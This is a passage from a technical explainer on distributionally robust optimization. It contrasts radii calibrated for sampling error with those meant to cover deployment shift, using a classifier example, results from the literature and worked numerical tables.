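Duchi and colleagues call their own approach generalized empirical likelihood because it allows other divergences and bounds quantities other than means, including the smallest achievable expected loss. In both versions, the worst-case calculation accounts for the variance, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it separately.

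### A convex substitute for the variance penalty

If the classifier is already fixed, DRO with this radius gives little more than the textbook confidence limit. It is more useful when the analyst still has to choose a decision. ERM compares sample averages without accounting for differences in their reliability, so it may choose a decision with erratic losses that has the lowest average by luck.

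One remedy is to minimize the upper confidence limit instead, which is the sample average plus a multiple of √(s²/n). Duchi and Namkoong credit this idea to Maurer and Pontil, who also noted that the limit is generally not convex, even if the loss is. Standard algorithms can reliably minimize a convex function because all its local minima are global, but they may stop at a poor solution when the function is not convex.

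Duchi and Namkoong illustrate the problem with the loss |θ − X|, where θ is the decision and X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The variance of the loss is 0.50 at θ = −0.25 and θ = 0.25, but 0.56 at θ = 0. The variance stops growing once θ reaches 2.

The certificate avoids this problem because its weights cannot be negative, a constraint that looked like a nuisance in the derivation. With fixed nonnegative weights, a weighted average of convex losses is convex, and the maximum of such averages is convex too. A negative weight would turn a convex loss into a concave term, and the certificate might no longer be convex.

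The same rule removes another flaw of the variance penalty. Suppose one decision has losses of 0, 10, 10 and 10, and another always loses 10. The first is never worse and is better in one case, but at r = 1/2 its variance-penalized score is 10.6 and the constant decision's is 10, so minimizing the score would select the constant decision. Both certificates are 10, so the certificate at least does not penalize the good outcome.

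Finding the best decision is fairly simple when the loss is smooth. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst-case weights for the current decision, then adjusts the decision to reduce the weighted average loss. Duchi and Namkoong give a method for finding the weights in roughly n log n time.

### Finite-sample guarantees and experiments

The calibration with ρ = 2.71 is a large-sample result. Duchi and Namkoong also prove finite-sample bounds that hold for every decision in a class at once. For losses between 0 and M, the expected loss under P is, with high probability, at most the certificate plus a term proportional to Mρ/n. The required ρ depends on how rich the class is. For linear models with d parameters, it must grow like d log n.

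These bounds are much looser than the asymptotic ones. For the single tested classifier, the simplest possible class, 95% confidence requires a chi-square radius of 0.0091 and an additional term of 1.7 percentage points. The resulting bound is 5.0%, more than twice the certificate of 2.23%. The theorem is a better guide to how the error depends on n and the variance than to the size of a bound in practice.

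It also limits the expected loss of the decision that the method selects. With high probability, this is at most the smallest value, over all decisions, of

expected loss + 2√(r × variance of the loss),

plus a constant times Mρ/n. If some decision has both a low expected loss and a low variance, the selected decision comes close to it, with an excess of order 1/n (up to logarithms) instead of 1/√n. Comparable bounds for ERM replace the variance with M times the expected loss, which is never smaller when losses lie between 0 and M. For a classifier that rarely fails, the difference is slight, since the variance is 0.0196 and the replacement is 0.02.

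A looser bound for ERM does not prove that ERM does worse, so Duchi and Namkoong construct a case in which it does do worse. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that is 0 with a small probability δ and otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1, so the true median is 0. The loss is |θ − x| − |x|, which is 0 for every x if θ = 0. ERM chooses θ = 1 whenever more than half the observations are 1, and θ = −1 whenever more than half are −1. Either mistake raises the expected loss by δ.

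With a chi-square ball, the estimate leaves 0 only if ones (or minus ones) outnumber all other observations by more than about n√r, where n is the sample size. If n = 10,000 and δ = 1/√n = 0.01, ERM makes a mistake in about 32% of samples. With r = 0.00027, a mistake requires more than 50.8% of the observations to be ones (or minus ones), which happens in about 0.8% of samples.

Duchi and Namkoong prove that in this problem their method's excess loss is at most 45 log(n)/n with high probability, while ERM's is at least 1/√n in a substantial share of samples. The bound on their method is below 1/√n only when n exceeds roughly 330,000, but the method can do better at much smaller n, as in the results for n = 10,000. Duchi and Namkoong call the example contrived.

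Their simulation has a similar design. The decision θ is a list of 50 numbers, and the loss is half its squared distance from a target v plus a random term that vanishes when θ = v. The true best decision is v, and it is also the only one whose loss does not vary. They repeated the experiment 1,200 times at each sample size and noise level. The average expected losses at one of the noise levels were:

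| Sample size | ERM | Robust method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.0076 |
| 500 | 0.0084 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 0.0042 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10,000 | 0.00041 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With 500 or more observations, the robust method found v almost exactly. The standard deviation of the loss increases in proportion to the distance from v, so the penalty has a sharp point at v, and random errors in the sample average are too small to move the solution away from it. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the setting favors their method. They also used the radius from their finite-sample theory, and the bound held in every run. At n = 10,000, that radius is about 0.17 in the units used here, roughly 600 times the certificate radius of 0.00027.

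They also compared the methods on real classification problems. One task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme will cut a given protein, with only 1,360 positives among 6,590 examples. Overall, they report that the robust method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. This is consistent with the worst-case weights, which are larger for examples with higher losses. ERM can keep its average loss low while doing badly on rare cases, but the robust method gives those cases more weight.

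### Why large samples leave little to gain

Even these advantages largely disappear when the loss is smooth and data are plentiful. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) shows that no small adjustment to ERM, whether by DRO or by an ordinary penalty, can improve the distribution of the optimality gap to leading order. This gap is the expected loss of the chosen decision under P minus the smallest achievable expected loss.

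The argument is easiest to follow with a single number as the decision. ERM misses the best decision by a random error of about Y/√n, where Y is normal with mean 0. A robust method adds a systematic shift. Near its minimum, a smooth expected loss is approximately a parabola, so the gap is proportional to the square of the total error. There are three possibilities:

- If the shift is much smaller than 1/√n, the method performs like ERM.
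- If the shift is much larger than 1/√n, it dominates the error, and the method performs worse.
- If the shift is c/√n for some constant c, the gap is proportional to (Y + c)²/n, compared with Y²/n for ERM.

Expanding the square gives Y² + c² + 2cY. The c² term always increases the gap. The 2cY term is as likely to be positive as negative for any given size of Y, so it adds variability without lowering the average. The expected gap doubles if c equals one standard deviation of Y and rises by 1% if c is a tenth of that. The adjusted method's gap is worse in *second-order stochastic dominance*, meaning that it is no better on average under any measure of harm that rises with the gap at a constant or increasing rate.

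A ball of radius ρ/n adds √ρ standard errors to the sample average, so it typically shifts the decision by an amount proportional to 1/√n, the same order as the random error. Duchi and Namkoong also find this shift, as an extra term in their large-sample analysis. It vanishes in some classical problems, including linear regression with normal errors and a correct model, because the variance of the loss is flat around the best parameters.

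Earlier work showed that ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, can always reduce mean squared error with a suitable penalty. Lam reconciles this with his own result by arguing that the reduction is of order 1/n², whereas the gap is of order 1/n. With 10,000 observations, the reduction would be about a ten-thousandth of the gap, up to constants. The penalty also changes the gap by a random amount of order 1/n^(3/2), which is larger than the reduction.

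The examples in which DRO clearly beat ERM do not meet the theorem's conditions. Lam assumes that the solution responds smoothly to the data and to the radius. In the median problem and the simulation, the standard deviation of the loss has a sharp point at the best decision, so the solution can stay exactly at that decision despite sampling error. Lam also holds the number of decision variables fixed while the sample grows, which poorly describes problems like the HIV task, with 50,960 features and 6,590 examples. He measures every gap under P, so his result does not rule out benefits when the deployment distribution differs from P.

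## Why a valid bound does not need the true distribution inside the ball

With 21 categories, the ball of radius 0.00027 around the classifier's test data almost never contains P, but its certificate bounds the failure rate under P in about 95% of samples.

### Coverage implies a valid certificate

Guo separates two events. Let x(ε) be the decision that DRO selects at radius ε, and J(ε) its certificate.

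- *Coverage*, C(ε): P lies in the ball of radius ε.
- *A valid certificate*, G(ε): E_P[loss of x(ε)] ≤ J(ε).

A coverage radius gives C(ε) a probability of at least 1 − β, and a certificate radius does the same for G(ε).

A certificate bounds the expected loss under every distribution in the ball, so it is valid whenever the ball contains the true distribution. G(ε) is therefore at least as probable as C(ε) at every radius. Every coverage radius is then also a certificate radius, so the smallest certificate radius is never larger than the smallest coverage radius. Guo states this for Wasserstein balls, but the proof works for any distance.

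The converse fails because a valid certificate requires less than coverage. For a fixed decision, the certificate is valid if the ball contains some distribution whose expected loss is at least as high as P's. Suppose the classifier's true failure rate were 2.2%, while the sample still showed 2%. Counting each of the 200 failures as 1.1 cases, and each correct case as slightly less than one, gives a distribution with a failure rate of 2.2%. Its chi-square divergence from the sample is 0.002²/0.0196, or 0.00020, so it lies in the ball. The certificate is therefore valid, even if the sample differs from P in other ways.

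A larger radius always makes coverage more likely, but it can make a certificate less reliable if DRO selects a new decision at each radius. Suppose decision A has an average loss of 0.30 in the sample and 0.35 under P. Decision B has a loss of 0.40 in every observed case but an average loss of 0.50 under P, because the sample missed some rare breakdowns. In a chi-square ball, B's certificate is 0.40 at every radius. While A's certificate is between 0.35 and 0.40, DRO selects A and the bound holds. At larger radii, A's certificate exceeds 0.40, so DRO selects B and the bound fails.

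### A ball that misses P

No chi-square ball around a sample contains a continuous P. The total variation distance between such a P and the sample is 1, the largest possible value. A total variation ball that contains P must therefore contain every distribution, as Liu and colleagues note, so its certificate is the largest possible loss.

In the example of the ten-dimensional cube, the chi-square ball of radius 2.71/n never contains P, but its certificate is still valid in about 95% of samples.

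P can lie in the ball when there are finitely many categories, but the probability can be very small. With 21 categories and a radius of 2.71/n, it is about 2 in a million, the probability that a chi-square variable with 20 degrees of freedom is at most 2.71.

| Categories | Chance that the ball of radius 2.71/n contains P | Chance that its certificate is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 56% | 95% |
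| 10 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 21 | 0.0002% | 95% |

Even with only two categories, correct and failed, the chance that the bound is valid differs from the chance that the ball contains the true distribution P. If the sample greatly overstates the failure rate, P falls outside the ball, but the certificate is still valid because it is above the true failure rate.

The gap widens because an expected loss is one number, while a distribution over 21 categories has 20 free dimensions. The sample can differ from P in 20 independent directions, and one can choose them so that the first is the error in the failure rate and the other 19 don't affect that rate (too many cases from one source, for example). P lies in the ball only if the squares of all 20 errors, in standard units, add up to at most 2.71, but each square averages 1, so their sum averages 20. The certificate is valid as long as the true failure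 rate is at most 1.645 standard errors above the observed one, whatever the other 19 errors are.

For the same reason, the coverage ball's bound on a single loss holds much more often than 95% of the time. At a radius of 31.4/n, the classifier's certificate of 2.8% is 5.6 standard errors above the observed failure rate. By the normal approximation, a bound set this way falls below the true failure rate in about one sample in 100 million.

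### Wasserstein balls that match only the best decision

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) makes the same point about Wasserstein balls. Covering P is sufficient for a valid certificate but not necessary, and the smallest radius that gives a valid certificate often shrinks much faster, as the sample grows, than the radius needed to cover P. In the cube example, the loss was the first of the ten numbers, and the Wasserstein certificate was the sample average plus the radius. A radius of 1.645 standard errors, or 0.0048, is therefore enough for 95% reliability. Covering P requires a radius of at least 0.33, which is about seventy times as large.

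*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) proposes a general rule for choosing a smaller radius. The best decisions for the distributions in the ball form a set of plausible decisions, which grows with the radius. The rule selects the smallest radius at which this set contains the best decision under P with a stated probability, such as 95%. The ball must therefore contain a distribution with the same best decision as P, but it need not contain P itself.

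The radius comes from a *profile function* R(θ), the least transport cost of turning the sample into a distribution for which θ is the best decision. A decision θ is plausible exactly when R(θ) is at most the radius. If θ* is the best decision under P, the required radius is therefore the 95% quantile of R(θ*). Moving the sample all the way to P is one way to make θ* best, so R(θ*) never exceeds the transport cost from the sample to P.

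Estimating a mean shows how much closer to the sample the alternatives to the true distribution can be. With squared error as the loss, the best decision under any distribution is its mean. The smallest change that gives the sample the right mean is to move every case by the error in the sample mean. For all ten means in the cube example together, this distance is below about 0.012 in 95% of samples of 10,000. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and Blanchet, Kang and Murthy prove the same rate for a broad class of estimation problems with a fixed number of dimensions.

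They apply the rule to the square-root LASSO, a form of linear regression that minimizes the root-mean-square error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They show that this method is equivalent to DRO with a suitable transport cost, where λ is the square root of the radius. The rule therefore also determines λ, which analysts often choose by cross-validation. For d predictors and an error probability of α, they obtain

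λ = [π/(π − 2)] × z/√n,

where z is the 1 − α/(2d) quantile of a standard normal variable. With α = 5%, going from ten predictors to a thousand raises z from 2.81 to 4.06, so λ increases by only 45%. In their experiments, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation.

The rule adapts empirical likelihood by replacing likelihood with transport cost. The analyst can then no longer rely on standard chi-square quantiles, because the quantile of R(θ*) usually depends on features of P that must be estimated.

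The stated probability also applies to the decision, not to the loss. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of one variable under squared-error loss and chooses the radius so that the true mean is plausible with 95% probability. In large samples, the certificate then bounds the expected loss about 99.7% of the time for a normal variable, but only about 92% of the time for an exponential one. The choice of radius accounts for error in the estimated mean, but the certificate must also cover error in the estimated variance, which is larger for exponential data.

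### Bounds for one loss in any dimension

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) bounds the expected loss directly, and the required radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Gao describes the result as the first finite-sample guarantee for general losses in Wasserstein DRO that avoids the curse of dimensionality. With a suitable radius, DRO balances the average loss on the sample against the variation of the loss, measured by its slope.

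The radius needed for a valid bound need not depend on the dimension. Suppose P is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, and fix a loss with slope at most 1 before seeing the data. In any number of dimensions, the probability that the expected loss exceeds the average over n draws by more than t is at most exp(−πnt²), which is 5% when n = 10,000 and t = 0.0098. If the loss is also convex and its maximum slope is 1, a Wasserstein radius of 0.0098 is therefore enough for the bound to hold with at least 95% probability.

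The ball needs a larger radius to contain the true distribution because the radius must also account for functions that depend on the sample, such as the distance to the nearest observed case. Nobody could specify that function before seeing the data, so a bound for a loss fixed in advance can ignore it.

The smaller radius requires other assumptions. According to the 2024 review by Blanchet and colleagues, such results typically require strong conditions on P, such as finitely many possible values or very light tails, and often add an error term of order 1/n to the certificate. If the analyst also uses the data to choose the decision, the loss is no longer fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues note that bounds that don't require the ball to contain P therefore typically require limits on the complexity of the class of losses. In a rich enough class, some loss could behave much like the distance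 to the nearest observed case.

In Guo's simulated portfolio problems, with five assets and 25 observations each, certificates were valid even when the ball did not contain P. Bootstrap radii averaged 0.029, and the resulting balls contained P in none of 4,000 problems, yet every certificate was valid. Radii that Guo calibrated for coverage averaged 0.138, and those balls contained P about 95% of the time. Their certificates were also all valid, but the decisions were no better than those from the bootstrap radii. The coverage figures are approximate because Guo used a numerical approximation of the Wasserstein distance, which differed from exact calculations by about 25% on average in a small check.

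### A valid threshold without coverage

The same distinction applies to quantiles. *Conformal prediction* uses past data to set limits that new cases will rarely exceed. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 scores and wants a threshold that is higher than at least 90% of future scores from P. She wants the method to produce such a threshold for 95% of samples.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to add a safety margin to the sample's 90th percentile. The conformal method uses a higher percentile. Its simplest version raises the level by √(log(1/β)/(2n)), which is 3.9 percentage points here, so the threshold is roughly the 93.9th percentile. DRO keeps the 90th percentile and adds a radius to it, measured in the units of the scores. The ball in this comparison uses a stricter Wasserstein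 distance, which is the farthest that any probability mass must move rather than the average.

For a given sample, the analyst can choose a DRO radius that produces exactly the conformal threshold. The threshold is then just as reliable for P, but Long and colleagues point out that the ball need not contain P with high probability. Their simulations include an extreme case, in which the scores follow an exponential distribution with a 90th percentile of 2.30. With 1,000 scores, the conformal threshold averaged 2.80, equivalent to a radius of about 0.5. No finite radius could cover P, because exponential scores have no upper limit and every sample has a largest value. Even a radius of 0.19 gave a high enough threshold in at least 95% of the 500 trials. (They tuned that radius by simulation, so it has no general guarantee.)

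The threshold depends only on the density of scores near one percentile, but coverage depends on the density everywhere. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the conformal margin is about 0.039, and the radius that Long and colleagues prove sufficient for coverage is 0.043. If the density stayed at 1 near the 90th percentile but fell to 0.1 elsewhere, the conformal margin would barely change, while the radius proven sufficient for coverage would rise to 0.43.

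### What a smaller ball gives up

A coverage radius works for any loss and any decision, whereas a certificate radius is specific to the task, as Guo notes. For the classifier, the ball of radius 31.4/n bounds every loss that depends only on the 21 categories, and all these bounds hold together with 95% probability. At radius 2.71/n, each bound has a 5% chance of failing. If the analyst used that radius for twenty losses with independent errors, all twenty bounds would hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

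The smaller ball also contains fewer distributions other than P. Suppose 5% of the test cases are hard and only that share changes. The coverage ball contains mixtures with up to 6.2% hard cases, while the ball of radius 2.71/n contains only those with up to 5.4%. With a million test cases, the limits would be 5.12% and 5.04%.

More data and sharper theorems both allow a smaller radius, which brings the certificate closer to the true loss under P. The bound remains valid even when P is outside the ball because the sample came from P, so statistical theory limits how far the sample average is likely to fall below the expected loss. This argument does not apply to a different distribution, which must lie inside the ball to be covered, so a smaller radius covers fewer such distributions.

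## Does a certificate against sampling error protect against later change?

The tested classifier has a certificate of 2.23%, from a ball of radius 0.00027, but it may fail 3% of the time in use. Someone who expects the certificate to limit failures in use is probably relying on an argument like this:

1. The certificate bounds the expected loss under every distribution in the ball.
2. The ball contains many distributions other than P.
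3. The deployment distribution will be close to P.
4. Therefore, the certificate bounds the expected loss in deployment.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of any ball with a positive radius around a sample of varied cases. The third is often reasonable if "close" has its ordinary sense, since many systems are used in conditions much like those they were tested in.

The conclusion still does not follow, because a distribution can be close to P in the ordinary sense and lie outside the ball. The argument becomes valid if the third premise is that the deployment distribution lies within this radius of the sample, here a chi-square divergence of at most 0.00027. That claim is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

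### Why the radius is no evidence about deployment

Calculating the radius cannot provide evidence about later change, because every quantity in the formulas for certificate and coverage radii, apart from the confidence level, describes P or the sample.

Suppose two companies buy the classifier based on the same test. In use, 5% of the first company's cases are hard, as in the test, but 10% of the second company's are. Both companies receive a radius of 0.00027 and a certificate of 2.23%, which is correct for the first company but wrong for the second. A more sophisticated formula that used only the test data would not help, because it would also give both companies the same radius.

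Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, make the broader point that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information about the shift beyond the training sample.

### How far the classifier's ball reaches

If the share of hard cases rises from 5% to h and nothing else changes, the chi-square divergence from the sample is

(h − 0.05)²/(0.05 × 0.95).

Setting this equal to 0.00027 gives h = 5.36%, the limit given earlier as 5.4%. A rise to 10% has a divergence of 0.0526, about 195 times the radius, so the deployment distribution is far outside the ball. Its failure rate of 3% exceeds the certified bound of 2.23%.

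Other changes could also raise the failure rate to 3%:

| Change | Divergence from the sample | Multiple of the radius | Largest test whose ball contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind of failure becomes 50% more common | 0.0051 | 19 | about 530 cases |
| The failure rate on hard cases rises from 21% to 41% | 0.012 | 45 | about 220 cases |
| The share of hard cases rises from 5% to 10% | 0.0526 | 195 | about 51 cases |
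| A new kind of case, on which the classifier always fails, makes up 1% of the total | infinite | infinite | none |

The first row shows the smallest reweighting of the test cases that produces a 3% failure rate. Every distribution with that failure rate is therefore outside the ball, at a distance from the sample of at least 19 times the ball's radius.

Changes outside the ball can also be harmless. If hard cases disappeared, the divergence would again be 0.0526, but the failure rate would fall to 1%. The certificate would still be above the true rate, even though its guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside the ball.

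### More data, less protection

To contain a rise to 10% hard cases, a ball of radius 2.71/n needs an n of about 51. Larger tests give smaller balls:

| Test cases | Largest share of hard cases in the ball | Certificate | Chance that the certificate is at least 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10% | 5.2% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 2.7% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 5.36% | 2.23% | less than one in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 5.04% | 2.02% | practically zero |

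The second and third columns are for a sample with the same proportions as P. The last column gives the probability that the certificate from a random sample covers the 3% failure rate in deployment. Even a certificate from 51 test cases does not cover it reliably, because in more than a third of such tests the classifier would not fail at all and the certificate would be zero.

This pattern is correct for sampling error. But testing more cases doesn't make future conditions more stable, so the margin of 0.02 percentage points after a million cases can't serve as an allowance for deployment shift.

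Li and colleagues make the same criticism of the theory in general. They note that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, and conclude that this makes DRO "a tool for mitigating overfitting" rather than a method for handling appreciable shifts.

### "Robust", "worst case" and "out-of-sample"

Some of the confusion comes from words such as *robust*, which can mean that a decision withstands either the chance composition of a sample or a change in the population. Long and colleagues credit DRO with both kinds of robustness in their introductory sections, but their formal problem statement separates them. When the test distribution may differ from P, they require a known bound on the distance between the two distributions. When the distributions are equal, they set that bound to zero, and only sampling error remains.

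In DRO, the *worst case* is the worst distribution in the ball, not the worst thing that could happen. For the classifier, as shown earlier, it raises the number of failures only from 200 to 223. A day on which 10% of cases are hard is worse than that, though it might seem ordinary to the people using the system.

Some authors use *out-of-sample* for new draws from P. In *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026), a section on "out-of-sample performance guarantees" sets the radius so that the ball contains the distribution that generated the sample with high probability. The paper distinguishes this radius from one that the user picks to express confidence in the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) also derives an out-of-sample guarantee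 from a concentration bound, and considers radii that shrink at a rate of about 1/√n. Both usages are correct, but a reader who thinks of next year's cases as "out of sample" could easily assume that the guarantees cover those cases even if the distribution changes.

Even the word *shift* can refer to sampling error. *Concave Certificates* (2026) has a section called "Generalization Bound under Wasserstein Shift", where the shift is the distance between the sample and P. Its size comes from a concentration bound and falls as the sample grows.

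### How recent papers state the condition

Many authors who promise protection against deployment shift state that the new distribution must lie within the radius. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, fix a radius ρ in advance and center the ball on P itself. Their bound applies to another distribution "as long as" it is within ρ of P. Learning from a sample adds a separate error, which shrinks as n grows, while ρ stays the same.

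*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) calls its method "robust to distribution shifts" and states in the same passage how much a shift weakens the guarantee. The method uses past problems for calibration to decide when to stop an optimization solver. If its guarantee holds with probability 90% without a shift, that probability falls to 85% under any distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05.

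A second version of this guarantee holds, with a stated confidence, for the particular calibration set the user has drawn. It subtracts a further allowance for sampling error, which at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 calibration problems and 0.43 points with 100,000. The allowance for the shift is 5 points in both cases.

Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, use a single ambiguity ball for both sampling error and deployment shift. They study yes-or-no decisions, such as which power plants to run, and distinguish two assumptions that can fail. One is that the test distribution equals the training distribution, and the other is that the sample represents it accurately. They fairly describe the learned policy as protected against sampling error and moderate shifts "whenever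 the true test distribution belongs to" the ball. The user tunes the radius, so the user still has to decide which shifts count as moderate.

The two kinds of radius do become mixed up in one recent preprint. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that the expected loss rises by at most ρ times a bound on the steepness of the loss. Their theorem assumes that the inputs in deployment follow a distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training distribution, and that the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not change. Under these assumptions the result is correct. But a remark about finite samples allows ρ to be a confidence bound on either of two distances:

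- the distance from the training distribution to the deployment distribution;
- the distance from the training distribution to the sample.

A certificate against sampling error covers P, the distribution that produced the sample, but it may not cover the distribution after a later change. Suppose a sensor's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P. With 10,000 readings, the distance from P to the sample is at most 0.014 with 95% confidence. If the sensor later drifts and every reading is 0.1 higher, the deployment distribution is 0.1 away from P. A loss with slope 1 can then rise by 0.1, about seven times the increase that a radius ρ of 0.014 allows for.

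### "Small shifts are covered"

In defence of the original argument, a ball sized for sampling error does contain some shifted distributions, so the certificate offers at least a little protection. In the classifier example, the certificate remains above the failure rate until the share of hard cases reaches 6.15%, even though the ball extends only to a share of 5.36%. This is because the worst case in the ball raises the weight of failures directly, whereas an increase in hard cases also adds many that the classifier gets right.

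These limits apply when the sample has the same proportions as P. Usually it does not, and sampling error then uses up part of the margin. If the deployment share of hard cases is 5.36%, a certificate with 95% nominal reliability bounds the failure rate in only about 87% of samples of 10,000. At 6.15%, it does so in about half. With a million test cases, it covers a rise to 5.36% in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

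The certificate covers only shifts about the size of the sampling error or smaller. Changes that look modest in practice can be larger. In simulations reported in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026), the reliability of a distributionally robust solution fell from 79.2% without a shift to 65.0% when demand was 5% higher and 26.7% when it was 20% higher.

A related method, *robust satisficing*, has the same limitation in part of its theory. Instead of a radius, the analyst sets a target slightly above the lowest average loss on the sample. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest k such that, under every distribution, however distant, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most k times that distribution's distance from the sample.

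Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) calculate in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* how large a shift robust satisficing can tolerate while keeping an error bound of the same order as without a shift. With n cases of m numbers each, the tolerated shift shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/max(m, 2)), the same rate as a Wasserstein coverage radius.

They think the slow rate in high dimension is partly offset because a larger shift is then tolerable. But the shift is tolerable because the bound already allows for a sampling error of the same order. For shifts beyond that size, their bound adds a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions, so it remains informative for someone who knows that distance.

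### "Conservative radii leave slack"

Many coverage radii are much larger than a single loss requires, and the excess can absorb some deployment shift. With 21 categories, the classifier's certificate is 2.8%, which stays above the failure rate until the share of hard cases reaches nearly 9%. In the ten-dimensional cube example, the certificate was at least 0.83 for a loss whose expected value was 0.5, so it would still be valid if that expected value later rose to 0.8.

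This protection is real, but its size depends on factors unrelated to future change. If the analyst records four categories instead of 21, the certificate drops to 2.4% and covers at most 7% hard cases. If she keeps the 21 categories but tests 100,000 cases, it covers about 6.2%. In the cube example, the loss depends only on the first of the ten numbers, so she could discard the other nine. A radius of 0.014 would then be enough to cover P, whereas all ten numbers require at least 0.33, and the certificate would be about 0.51. It would no longer cover a rise to 0.8, even though neither the decision nor the outside world had changed.

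Researchers also treat this slack as a defect and try to remove it. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) addresses the slow shrinkage in high dimension by using knowledge of the causal structure to construct the empirical distribution differently. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) describes its own rate as conservative in high dimension and suggests that sharper rates might depend on a smaller, intrinsic dimension. A user who relied on the slack for protection against deployment shift would lose some of that protection if a tighter bound led to a smaller radius.

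An analyst who wants an allowance for shift can add one deliberately and state its size. She can then keep it when the sample grows or the theory improves.

### "The ball contains the models that the data cannot reject"

The most principled defence comes from economics. A cautious decision-maker cannot guard against every possible model, so she must limit which alternatives she considers. One reasonable limit is to include only those that the available data cannot clearly distinguish from her reference model.

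Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) made this idea precise with *detection-error probabilities*. Suppose a statistician sees n observations from one of two equally likely models and picks the model under which the data are more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one. It is 0.5 if the models are indistinguishable and approaches 0 as they become easier to distinguish. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) follows earlier work in accepting alternative models with a detection-error probability of at least 0.2.

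*Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) applies the same idea to a whole neighborhood around a reference model. It sets the neighborhood's size so that every model in it has a detection-error probability of at least some level p. The stated aim is to "calibrate the fear of misspecification" and to make "large" and "small" deviations interpretable.

For two nearby distributions with a chi-square divergence of D, the result can be written down directly. The logarithm of their likelihood ratio over n independent observations is approximately normal, with a mean of nD/2 in favor of the true model and a standard deviation of √(nD). The statistician makes a mistake when it falls on the wrong side of zero, so

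detection-error probability ≈ Φ(−½√(nD)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A threshold of 0.2 gives √(nD) = 1.68, or D = 2.83/n. With 10,000 cases, this is a radius of 0.00028, almost the same as the classifier's certificate radius of 0.00027. The two rules have different motivations, but they lead to nearly the same ball.

They therefore depend on the sample size in the same way. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* uses 240 periods for comparability with other studies, and notes that the detection-error probability would be considerably higher with the 74 periods in its own calibration. By the approximation above, an alternative with a probability of 0.20 over 240 periods would have a probability of about 0.32 over 74. In the classifier example, a rise to 10% hard cases meets the threshold of 0.2 only if the test has no more than about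 75 cases.

This dependence makes sense if the analyst is unsure which distribution produced the data and expects the same distribution to continue, because more observations then rule out more alternatives. But the distribution could later change to one that the data ruled out as their source. The 10,000 test cases are strong evidence that the share of hard cases under P was not 10%, but even a test ten times larger would not be evidence that the share will stay below 10% next year.

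Econometricians disagree about a similar question, whether to assume that a model's errors are about as large as the sampling uncertainty. Some of their methods do. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) avoids this assumption because data often reject standard models decisively, which means the errors are larger. It cites a division of labor proposed by Huber and Ronchetti, in which robust methods protect against small deviations that are hard to detect, while diagnostics and better modeling deal with large ones.

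Given that division, the best defence may be that a small ball is adequate if someone also monitors the system in use, because large shifts are easy to detect once new cases arrive. With about 300 deployment cases labeled as easy or hard, the probability of mistaking a 10% share for a 5% share, or the reverse, is about 5%. But the protection against large shifts then comes from the monitoring. It begins only after the system has handled some cases from the new distribution, and it requires someone to record the characteristic that has changed.

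### Questions that identify the radius

A certificate is usually reported as a single number, so the reader has to find out where its radius came from. A few questions are usually enough:

| Question | Radius for sampling error | Radius for deployment shift |
|---|---|---|
| Does it shrink toward zero as more cases arrive from P? | Yes | No |
| What determines it? | Sample size, confidence level, and features of P or of the loss | Evidence or a judgment about how conditions may change |
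| Could it differ between two deployments that rely on the same test? | No | Yes |
| Under which distributions is the bound meant to hold? | P | Every deployment distribution within the stated distance |

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a radius that shrinks to zero as the calibration sample and the number of simulated scenarios grow. This is appropriate if the calibration cases come from the population in which the system will operate, because the ambiguity ball then shrinks toward the current deployment distribution. However, the shrinking radius does not allow for later shifts in that population.

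A radius chosen by cross-validation might have no explicit formula in n, so it helps to check whether the validation cases came from the original sample or from deployment.

The distribution named in a paper's theorem is a better guide to whether a certificate covers later change than the word "robust" in the title. Guo's condition for a valid certificate, for example, refers to "the data-generating law", which is P. A claim about deployment also needs a condition on the deployment distribution.

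It also helps to convert the radius into a familiar quantity. A chi-square radius of 0.00027 means little to most readers, but they can judge whether the share of hard cases is likely to stay below 5.36%. If that share varied between 3% and 10% over the past year, the ball is too small to contain that year's conditions.

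## Fixed radii that are meant to cover deployment shift

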